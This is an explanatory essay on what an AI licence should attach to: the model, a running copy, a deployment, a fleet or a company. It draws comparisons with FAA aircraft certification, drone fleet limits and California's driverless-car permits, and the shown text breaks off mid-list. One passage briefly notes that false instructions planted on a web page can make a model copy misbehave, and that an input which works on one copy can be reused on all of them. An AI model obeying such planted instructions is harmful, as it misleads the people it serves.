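# The Unit of Licensing for AI Systems: Model, Instance, Deployment or Fleet

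## What a licence attaches to when software runs as many copies

A licence is a permission that a public authority gives in advance, on conditions, and can later withdraw. Governments license doctors, nuclear reactors and people who carry guns, and over the past few years legislators, AI companies and academics have proposed licences for artificial intelligence (AI) too. It is clear what a doctor's or a reactor's licence attaches to, but not what an AI licence would attach to, because an AI model is essentially a file of numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the file can run one copy or a million, each with different instructions and work. The unit of licensing is the thing for which a regulator grants or withdraws a licence. For AI, that could be the model, a single running copy, a product that one organisation builds on the model, all the copies that one operator controls, or a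 company.

The choice of licensing unit determines what the regulator examines, who holds the approval and answers for it, which changes need fresh approval, and what stops when the regulator withdraws the licence temporarily (suspension) or permanently (revocation).

### Licence, registration and liability

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which compares the main proposals for AI rules in the United States, defines a licensing regime as one that lets someone do what the law otherwise prohibits. The regulator must carry out a review before it grants permission. A vaccine maker, for instance, must send its laboratory and clinical studies to the US Food and Drug Administration and wait for the agency to review them.

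Registration requires less than licensing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes it as a requirement that people, companies or products be known to a government agency before they may lawfully take part in a market. Her proposed registry for frontier models, the most capable of their time, would require developers to disclose how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but would not require them to meet any standard.

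The names are a poor guide to which regime applies. American pesticide "registration" involves a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval, so Guha and colleagues treat it as effectively a licence. In federal administrative law, the U.S. Code (2016) counts a permit, a certificate, a charter and even a registration as a "license". Hadfield's registry would require commercial buyers to check that a model's registration was valid, possibly each time their software called on the model, so suspending the registration could halt the model quickly. That would work like suspending a licence, even though nobody examines the model before it is registered.

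Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that a June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for AI laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly stated that nothing in it should be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

Under liability law, nobody needs permission to start, and a court decides who pays for any harm after it happens. The injured party must therefore be able to identify and locate whoever the law holds liable, whether that is the user or the developer. Hadfield wants AI agents (systems that take actions through tools, often over many steps) to be registered for this reason.

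The AI industry also uses "licence" to mean the terms on which a developer lets others use or redistribute a model, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines licences in this sense. These are private terms rather than permission from a regulator.

### One model, two companies

Suppose a developer, the organisation that trains a model, sells access to one model. Two companies become deployers, organisations that put an AI system to use. An online pharmacy instructs the model to answer customers' questions about medicines, lets it read the stock list and forbids it to alter prescriptions. A freight broker instructs the same model to book lorries and gives it an email account and a means of payment. The broker also has a second set-up, which chases unpaid invoices. The pharmacy keeps 1,000 copies running and the broker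 2,000.

The model here is the trained artifact, defined by its architecture (the plan of its computations) and its weights (the learned numbers). An agent configuration is the set of instructions, tools and permissions that each company gives the model. An instance is a running copy with its own context and task. A deployment is a model configured and offered by one organisation for a particular use, so the pharmacy has one deployment and the broker has two. The broker's fleet is all 2,000 copies it runs under common control.

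Engineers who issue digital credentials have had to distinguish the same levels. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity. At the model level, the pharmacy's system and the broker's are indistinguishable because both run the same weights, and this identity lasts until somebody retrains the model. The agent level covers the configuration, which includes the standing instructions, persona and tools. All of these can change while the weights stay the same, and most weaknesses in identity arise at this level. The workload level identifies one process on one machine. The process is often short-lived, and a single configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A credential at this level proves that a trusted process is connected, but it doesn't show what that process will do next.

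Delegated identity, the fourth kind, records on whose behalf an agent acts and within what limits, as when the broker authorises a copy to spend the broker's money. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model, an agent or a workload can each carry such a grant, so delegated identity can apply at any of the other levels rather than forming a separate one. They also warn that hundreds of copies can present the same credential, which complicates licensing instances individually.

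In the example, the answers to the four practical questions are quite different depending on which unit is licensed. The table shows the natural version of each unit, but a legislature could mix them.

| Unit | What the regulator examines | Who answers | What needs fresh approval | What stops on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, across many possible uses | The developer | Retraining | All 3,000 copies, at both companies |
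| Instance | One running copy | Whoever runs it | Each new copy | One copy, which an identical one can replace |
| Deployment | The pharmacy's product, on questions about medicines | The pharmacy | New instructions, tools or weights | The pharmacy's 1,000 copies |
| Fleet | The broker's monitoring and control of its copies | The broker | A new kind of work, or new controls | The broker's 2,000 copies |
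| Company | The developer's security, staff and procedures | The developer | A change in those procedures | Everything the developer offers |

Existing proposals attach the licence to different things. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and a further licence to develop one, on the ground that someone could steal a model before its release. It leaves open whether each licence should cover the activity or the organisation.

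Guha and colleagues describe a difficulty with licensing the model. Crash tests imitate real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular task when it leaves training, so the examiner has no specific conditions to reproduce. They also ask when an update is large enough that the developer should have to reapply. Developers update models to fix bugs and keep up with changing conditions, so requiring a new application for every update would delay fixes, while a lax rule would let the approved model gradually become a different one.

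### Where the model ends and the system begins

A regulator choosing between the model and the deployment needs a clear line between them, but current law blurs it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of an AI system or something close to it, and 43 of an AI model. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, whose account of a "model" changed between 2019 and 2024 from a representation of the outside world to almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. The problem carries over into the EU's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model, as the paper's conference abstract notes.

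Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture. The system is then one or more models, plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, the model excludes the pharmacy's instructions and stock list but includes an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that the pharmacy trains and attaches to the original. Filters that screen questions or answers are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters and some are plain rules.

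The line is clear enough to administer, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous a change is. If the licence covers only the model, adding an adapter that makes the copies more polite changes what is licensed, while deleting the instruction that forbids them to alter prescriptions does not. Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle how large a change must be to make a new model.

Two of their cases show how this boundary affects real decisions. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added around the model drew out the behaviour. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, although the complaint was partly about the model. The service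 came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may well have remained in the model's weights, which the remedy did not address.

### Pooling test results across copies

Copying gives a regulator one large advantage, because tests on one copy can count as evidence about the others. Suppose the pharmacy runs 300 trial conversations on each of its 1,000 copies and sees no dangerous answer.

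A system with a clean record can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p per conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts needed as 29 clean trials for a bound below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

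Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, and it comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note written especially for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses the rule to plan its experiments. Asserting a damage rate under 1% requires a few hundred clean runs in each condition.

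With 300 clean trials, one pharmacy copy has a bound of about 1 in 100. Pooling all 300,000 trials lowers the bound to about 1 in 100,000. A regulator that licensed each copy on its own record would have to use the higher bound, but one that licensed the deployment could use the lower one, provided two conditions hold.

The copies must be alike in everything that affects the failure. Shared weights are not enough, because a model's spotless record at booking lorries is little evidence of how it will handle drug interactions. The pharmacy's copies do match, but only while their configuration stays the same. If their instructions change, somebody has to repeat the trials or argue that the old ones still apply. The trial conversations must also resemble real customers' conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents, warns that such certificates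 hold only under assumptions of this sort, which audits do not test.

The trials must also be independent, which they may not be if the pharmacy puts the same 300 questions to every copy. The standard correction in survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats of each question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 1,000 repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is about 101, so the 300,000 trials are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones, and the bound weakens to roughly 1 in 1,000. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on agents that use tools, repeated 24 tasks throughout its trials, so it bases its conclusions on estimates that group the results by task.

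When tested, failures sometimes do prove close to independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition for streaks of failures, and found so little sign of them that assuming independence made the confidence intervals at worst about 7% too narrow. But such a check would not detect a fault that lies dormant in every copy until an outside event triggers it.

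### When all the copies fail together

Suppose each of the pharmacy's copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. Staff who can fix 20 failures a day will nearly always keep up.

Suppose instead that the failures have a common cause, such as a change in a supplier's drug labels that every copy misreads. No copies fail on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day, so the staff are idle for months and then swamped. The average is still 10 failures a day and each copy still has a 1% risk, so a regulator examining copies one at a time would record the same figure in both cases.

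A shared fault also makes the pooled evidence misleading. When all 1,000 copies share the fault, one clean day counts as only one trial. Treating it as 1,000 trials would put the daily failure rate below 0.3% by the rule of three, even though the true rate is 1% and 99 days in 100 are clean anyway. By the *R-BED* count, the pharmacy would need 299 clean days to bring the bound under 1%, however many copies it ran.

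A second copy is not a dependable check on the first, because their failures may not be independent. If two copies each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Where the dependence is unknown, *R-BED* assumes nothing about it and allows the chance that both fail to be as high as the smaller of the two individual chances. Here that is 1 in 100, no better than having one copy.

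The worry extends beyond any one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to every application built on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers the effect on applicants. Someone wrongly rejected by one bank's software can normally try another bank, but this helps much less if the second bank uses the same underlying model. The paper therefore focuses on the chance that all the models fail the same person, rather than on each model's own error rate.

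Using several models may help less than hoped. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated financial markets and fed them adversarial information. The agents failed together, which raised tracking error, a measure of deviation from a reference value, to five to seven times the level produced by noise alone. The paper argues that buying from more providers does not remove the main cause, and recommends auditing whole populations of models as well as testing single ones. These results come from simulations, and how the effect grows with the number of agents remains untested. If the effect holds in real markets, even licensing each model would leave part of the risk uncovered.

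Withdrawing a licence can disrupt many businesses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers AI risk from an insurer's perspective, lists the abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model among the events that could change many firms' risks at the same time. If a regulator suspends the model's licence over bad advice at the pharmacy, the broker can't book lorries that afternoon, even if the fault lay in the pharmacy's instructions. If the regulator suspends only the pharmacy's deployment and the fault was in the weights, the broker's 2,000 copies keep running with the same fault.

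## Aircraft certificates for the design, the single aircraft and the operator

Aircraft regulators face a version of this problem. One airliner design flies as thousands of nearly identical aircraft under many owners, and an accident may be caused by the design, one aircraft or the way an airline operates it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves the design, the factory that builds the aircraft, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it.

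### Four approvals for one airliner

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new airliner, builds 500 and sells one to an airline. The manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704* (OpenJurist), the FAA issues the certificate once it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured" and meets the minimum standards. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (14 CFR Part 21, eCFR) requires the manufacturer to submit drawings, test reports and calculations. The manufacturer must also fly the aircraft for at least 150 hours to show that its equipment is reliable, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type new to certificated aircraft. If the existing standards don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

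The approved "type design" covers drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and mandatory maintenance limits. It must also include any other data an inspector needs to judge later aircraft of the type by comparison, so the FAA approves the design partly as a standard for checking copies. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, and the manufacturer can sell it or license it to another builder.

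A factory can build a sound design badly, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. Under the statute, this certificate permits the manufacturer to produce a "duplicate" of the approved aircraft. The FAA examines how the factory's quality system controls design data, checks suppliers' parts and deals with parts that don't match the drawings. The system must include a flight test of each aircraft, unless the aircraft will be exported unassembled. The manufacturer cannot transfer the certificate and must immediately tell the FAA about any change to the quality system that may affect inspection or airworthiness.

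An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. A new aircraft built under a production certificate qualifies without further evidence, although the FAA may inspect it. A manufacturer that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft. The certificate passes to the next owner with the aircraft and stays in force only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules. Approving the design alone would not be enough, because two aircraft that left the factory in the same week may be in very different condition ten years later.

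Finally, the airline needs an operating certificate. Under the legal test in the FAA's *Update to Air Carrier Definitions* (2022), the holder must be "properly and adequately equipped and able to operate safely". The FAA investigates the airline before making that finding. The law forbids operating as an air carrier without the certificate or in breach of its terms.

Withdrawing each kind of certificate stops something different. Suspending an airworthiness certificate grounds one aircraft. An airline that loses its operating certificate has to stop flying, whatever aircraft it uses. ValuJet, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying for more than three months in 1996 after a fatal crash and an FAA inspection that found maintenance problems, while other airlines kept flying the same model of DC-9. Suspending a type certificate can ground every aircraft of that design. The FAA suspended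 the DC-10's type certificate in June 1979, after an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 at take-off in Chicago and the crash killed 273 people.

Investigators later found that the airline's mechanics had damaged the engine mounting by using a forklift to remove the engine and its support in one piece. Although the trouble had begun largely in maintenance, the FAA could not rule out the design as the cause while inspectors were finding damage on other DC-10s, so it grounded the type for about five weeks. Even with several units of licensing available, a regulator has to choose which one to act on before it knows the cause.

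### Which design changes need approval

Guha and colleagues asked how large an update to an AI model must be to require a new application. For aircraft, Part 21 covers this question with graded rules.

A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA can agree to a method for approving minor changes before the manufacturer submits data. Any other design change is major, and the applicant must supply the data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the standards.

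A manufacturer that holds the type certificate can apply to amend it to cover a major change, or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else who makes a major change must apply for a supplemental certificate. A firm that converts passenger jets into freighters, for example, doesn't need to own the original design. Its supplemental certificate consists of the original type certificate plus the FAA's approval of the change, and other companies need the firm's written permission to use the conversion. If a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the aircraft almost from scratch, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

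These categories depend on how a change affects safety, regardless of which part is changed. Sun and colleagues instead draw the boundary around the model. Under the aircraft test, the pharmacy's politeness adapter would probably be a minor change, and deleting the instruction against altering prescriptions would be a major one.

The regulations also cover designs that change gradually. When the FAA decides whether a change is "significant", it considers the change together with all earlier relevant ones. A significant change generally has to meet current standards, while a lesser one may meet older ones. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The eCFR text allows exceptions, for instance where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add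 little to safety.

Even so, one type certificate can cover designs made decades apart. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amendment to a type certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967.

### Reports and orders across a whole type

After delivery, the manufacturer must still report engine failures, fires caused by equipment and certain other faults to the FAA, normally within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred.

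For twin-engine airliners that fly far from the nearest suitable airport, the FAA also uses evidence from the whole type. Manufacturers report the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet each month, or each quarter if their record is good. They must issue instructions to operators that keep the 12-month average at or below a ceiling. The ceiling is one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours for aircraft approved to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, one per 50,000 for approvals up to 180 minutes and, with an exception for some North Pacific flights, one per 100,000 beyond that. No single airline could gather enough shutdowns to estimate such rates well, so the regulation relies on pooled evidence from aircraft that are alike in the relevant ways.

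When the evidence indicates an unsafe condition that may exist in other aircraft of the type, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that specifies the affected products, the work their operators must do and the deadline. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation. The directive still applies if the owner has altered the aircraft, and the owner must then ask the FAA to approve another way of complying.

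Some directives require little work. In one, the FAA gave operators 30 days to revise their maintenance programmes to cut the permitted life of a cooling plate in an engine's turbine from 6,100 cycles to 3,100, because the plate's failure could have thrown high-energy debris into the aircraft. If a directive requires a new design, the manufacturer, as holder of the type certificate, must submit one at the FAA's request and, after approval, make the details available to all operators. Each operator must then carry out the repair on its own aircraft.

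### The 737 MAX

Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

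The FAA first responded with an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November 2018, which required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling such an event. The directive reached operators across the type, but it left the software defect in place and relied on crews to recognise the problem in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

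On 13 March the FAA issued an emergency order that barred US airlines from flying the MAX and anyone from flying it in US airspace, except for special flights without passengers. Other countries had already grounded the aircraft, of which there were 387 worldwide. The FAA's order prohibited operation but left the type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design, in force.

The FAA lifted the US grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and issued a new airworthiness directive. Operators had to install software that compares two sensors and stops MCAS from activating repeatedly, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual and update the cockpit displays. This repair to the design also required checks on individual aircraft and airlines. Each aircraft needed a test of its sensor system and a flight without passengers before it returned to service, and the FAA had to approve each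 US airline's revised pilot training.

Boeing employees had been issuing airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf, but in November 2019 the FAA announced that it would issue the certificate for every new MAX itself. Each aircraft built during the grounding had to pass an FAA inspection. The FAA issued all the certificates until September 2025, when it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternating weeks. Withdrawing Boeing's authority to issue certificates increased scrutiny of each aircraft without changing the type certificate or stopping production.

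Congress tightened the approval of designs too. An examiner must know what a design can do before approving it, and the FAA's difficulty in the MAX case began with a lack of that knowledge. Boeing had expanded MCAS during development, and the FAA staff who set pilot-training requirements learned of the expansion only after the first crash. Since December 2020, applicants for a large airliner's type certificate have had to disclose details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The statute, as published by OpenJurist, also requires the FAA to set several points during certification to reassess whether changes have made a system novel. Knowingly withholding the information carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

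### The Airbus A320 recall

The A320 case also involved a flight-control fault across a type, but airlines corrected most of the aircraft over a weekend. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost height, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, and traced the weakness to a recent version of the computers' software.

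On 28 November 2025 Airbus told airlines to act, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which oversees the A320's design, issued an emergency airworthiness directive. The FAA issued its own for American aircraft. The European directive took effect at the end of 29 November and required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for a few positioning flights without passengers.

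The action covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. Engineers restored the previous software version on most of them, taking two or three hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft needed new hardware and took longer. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

Airlines could move this quickly because they had an earlier, approved version to go back to. The MAX had no such version, because MCAS had been part of its design since it entered service. This is a practical reason to require AI developers to keep a previous approved model ready to run. Suspending the latest model would then be less likely to halt every business that depends on it.

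The A320 type certificate covered the whole family, but the emergency directive also applied more narrowly, only to aircraft with the suspect computers. A320s with a different version of the software could keep flying, because the regulator knew which configuration each aircraft had.

### A fault in one aircraft

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel filled an opening that some airlines use as an exit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had taken the panel out to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that the approved design required to hold it in place.

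When a fault is confined to one aircraft, the natural remedy is to ground and repair that aircraft. The FAA could not know on the first day that this fault was confined to one, so it grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel. Later that month, it began letting each aircraft return to service after its own inspection. Some airlines found loose hardware on other aircraft. The inspections worked because a missing bolt is visible and belongs to a particular airframe. Inspecting each MAX for MCAS would have been pointless because every one had it.

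The FAA then capped Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. Boeing kept its production certificate but could not increase production until quality improved. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for faults in the company's quality system and other violations, including presenting two unairworthy aircraft for certificates.

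### Drones and the size of a fleet

An airline with 20 aircraft and one with 800 need the same general kind of operating certificate. For drones, the FAA has proposed that the kind of approval an operator needs should depend partly on the number of aircraft.

On 7 August the FAA (2025) proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Until it finalizes them, the FAA will keep treating drone deliveries as air-carrier flights that need an operating certificate under the existing Part 135. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The numbers below come from the proposal and could change.

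Drones under Part 108 would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards, and the FAA would accept the drones' airworthiness on that basis. Most of the scrutiny would move from the drone to its operator, which would need a permit or a certificate.

A permit would be the quicker route and is meant for lower-risk work. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive says package delivery would be limited to 100 aircraft of up to 55 pounds each, over areas no more densely populated than "Category 3", which includes suburbs. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) specifies that the 100 are "active" aircraft and may not carry hazardous materials. The law firm Pillsbury gives a cap of 25 aircraft for agriculture, surveying and public-interest work, although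 DLA Piper gives 10 for agriculture.

A delivery company would need a certificate to operate more than 100 active drones, use heavier drones or fly over more densely populated areas. The FAA would review the planned operations thoroughly before issuing the certificate and supervise the company more closely afterwards. The company would also have to set up a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. Its operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary.

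A numerical limit like this makes sense because a control room that can handle one drone losing its connection may not cope with 50 at once, and because more flights mean more chances of hitting something. The limit is also easy to state and check. But the number of drones is only a rough guide to the danger, since 100 drones that each fly for one hour a day do less flying than 20 that each fly for eight.

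Companies could also get around the limit. Suppose a business that wants to run 180 delivery drones sets up two subsidiaries with 90 drones each. Both lease their aircraft from the parent, use the same software and share a control room. Each subsidiary stays under the limit and needs only a permit, but one failure in the control room or the software still affects 180 drones, and neither subsidiary has had to build the safety management system that the limit was meant to require.

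To prevent this, the FAA could count all aircraft under common control, whichever company's name is on the permit. Ownership alone would be a poor test, since a franchise might have independent owners who all rely on one control room. Operators' records would help show common control, because the FAA would require them to log each flight with the drone's registration number and the names of the staff on duty, and to report each drone's total flight hours. A supervisor whose name appears in two companies' logs on the same afternoon would be good evidence of a single fleet. The FAA would also approve the area in which each operator flies, and two applications for the same streets and landing sites should prompt it to check whether the operators are under common control.

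Some splitting would be legitimate. If the two companies have separate staff, software and control rooms, a breakdown at one leaves the other running, and the limit has kept each operation small, as intended. The FAA should object only when the companies are separate on paper but share control of their operations.

The word "active" would also let an operator own 300 drones and rotate them so that no more than 100 are in service at once. That may do no harm if the concern is the number of drones overhead, but the spares should count if the concern is whether the operator can maintain all its aircraft. The rule needs to specify when drones are counted, because fleets change quickly. The National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, told the FAA that some operators register thousands of airframes at once and replace them much faster than conventional aircraft. NBAA (2025) therefore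 called individual registration numbers for every drone "untenable" and asked the agency to accept the serial numbers that drones already broadcast.

Rules about control would not reveal a fault shared by independent companies. Ten unrelated permit holders could each fly 100 drones of the same make with the same defective software. That would put 1,000 aircraft at risk without any holder exceeding the limit. The FAA would have to find the fault through the manufacturer and its design, so a licence based on fleet size cannot replace approval of the aircraft type.

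### How well the comparison fits AI

Checking that a duplicate matches the original is the easiest part of the aircraft system to copy for AI. An aircraft factory needs inspectors, supplier controls and a test flight for each aircraft. A software inspector can compare the hash of a model's file, a short code computed from its contents, with that of the original. The codes will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file has changed. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. The regulator would still need assurance that the computer is running the file that the inspector checked, but it would not need to issue anything like a production certificate for every data centre.

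The check may even be too strict. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs more cheaply. The rounded version fails the comparison even though it may behave almost identically. An aircraft part, by contrast, can vary within a stated tolerance and still conform. A regulator could approve several versions of a model together, but it would need tests of their behaviour to know whether they are similar enough.

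An airworthiness certificate also covers whether the particular aircraft is in condition for safe operation. A matching hash can't establish this for an AI system, because the answer depends on much besides the weights. The freight broker's copies, unlike the pharmacy's, can spend money. A copy with long-term memory may have stored a wrong dosage last month and repeat it today. An adapter can change a model's answers without changing the original file, so checking only that file would miss it. Full fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, does change the weights, but the hash would show only that they had changed, not whether the change was dangerous.

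Two identical copies of a model may also behave differently because of their surroundings, for example if one reads a trustworthy database and the other reads a web page where somebody has planted false instructions. Surroundings can affect aircraft too, as the A320's sensitivity to solar radiation showed, but designers can usually describe the weather, loads and speeds an aircraft will meet. That is why the type certificate includes operating limits. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions, and some users will deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. Once they find an input that works on one copy, they can try it on all the others.

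Type certification also combines testing with engineering analysis. FAA guidance for large airliners expects a catastrophic failure of a system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore also use calculations about known materials, separate backup systems and the ways parts fail. No accepted method similarly derives a language model's failure rate from its weights, so approval of a model would have to rely much more on tests, limits on its use and reports from the field.

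Aircraft certification is also slow compared with AI development. An application for a large airliner's type certificate stays valid for five years, and the applicant can normally follow the standards in force when it applied. An AI developer may release several models in that time. If regulators copied the procedure unchanged, they would approve models after customers had switched to newer ones.

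Orders to correct a fault could be carried out faster than in aviation, but only for some copies of a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours, whereas engineers would have to visit each of 6,000 aircraft. If people have downloaded the weights, there may be no register of who has them and no way to make them install the correction. An airworthiness directive depends on a register of aircraft, identifiable operators and a manufacturer that still has duties to them.

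The more useful lesson for AI is to let different approvals cover different sources of risk. A developer could hold an approval for the model. A company that adds an adapter or powerful tools could need something like a supplemental type certificate, limited to the change it made. A company that runs thousands of copies could need an operator's certificate covering its monitoring and staff. The number of copies would be an even weaker basis for the operator's certificate than the number of drones, because an operator can start or stop a thousand copies in minutes and can do the same work with fewer copies on faster hardware. The number of transactions, or the amount of money the agents can spend, would be harder to disguise.

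Certificates for individual copies make sense in fewer cases. A copy that starts fresh for each customer and closes after two minutes has no history to inspect. An agent that has handled the broker's accounts for a year, with its own memory and a growing set of permissions, is more like an aircraft with a logbook. Its operator could inspect the memory at intervals and, unlike a mechanic with a worn wing, restore an earlier state if something had gone wrong.

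## California's permits for driverless fleets

For driverless cars, California combines in one permit much of what the FAA approves separately for aircraft. A company that wants to run driverless taxis there needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The permit covers every car the company runs with the approved driving system in the approved conditions. California has no equivalent of a type certificate for the driving software alone.

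The state legislature first allowed self-driving cars on public roads in 2012, for testing with a driver, and the DMV began allowing them without a driver in April 2018. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted much more detailed rules. These rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), give the department new powers over companies and allow driverless lorries in the state.

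### Three permits, one holder

A company progresses through three permits. A drivered testing permit lets it test cars with a trained driver in the driver's seat, a driverless testing permit lets it test with that seat empty, and a deployment permit lets it operate outside a testing programme. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the permit holder is always the "manufacturer", a term that includes a company that buys ordinary cars and installs its own driving system. Companies can't charge for rides while testing. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to a briefing paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

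Each step up requires test miles on public roads, spread across the conditions in which the company wants to operate. For an ordinary driverless car, the company must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it can deploy. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, such as lorries, need 500,000 miles at each step, and the company can drive up to 400,000 of those outside California. Vehicles that go no faster than 25 miles per hour need only 10,000. A car that relies on a person in the driver's seat to take over can go straight from testing with a driver to deployment.

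Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. That distance is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of crash shows only that such crashes probably happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, which is little more than a typical American drives in a year. The regulations don't require the test miles to be free of crashes. They also don't require the cars to use the same version of the software throughout, so a company could make a big change in the final week and still count all the earlier miles.

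During testing, the DMV tracks individual cars. The company must give each car's identification number, licence plate and software version, and it must submit an application and pay $70 to add a car to its driverless testing permit. Testing permits last two years. A deployment permit lists makes and models instead of individual cars, and it has no expiry date.

### Operating conditions and the safety case

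Every applicant for driverless testing or deployment must define an operational design domain, the conditions in which its system is designed to drive. One company might choose San Francisco streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, at any time of day, except in heavy fog. To deploy its cars, the company must also certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. These limits give the DMV specific conditions to examine, which Guha and colleagues found were missing for general-purpose AI models.

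The company must also submit a description of its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The company must explain what happens when a component fails and when every component works but the system misjudges the situation. It must also cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. Much of the required material concerns the company rather than the software, including how it maintains the fleet, trains the staff who help cars remotely and investigates crashes. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review this material.

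Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that federal regulators have only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments and do not approve the ones they receive. California requires a safety case, and the DMV can refuse a permit if it finds the case unconvincing. But the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has wide discretion to decide what counts as safe enough.

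### Which changes need fresh approval

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which a company must amend its deployment permit. The company must apply if it wants to:

- change the car's level of automation;
- drive on a new type of road;
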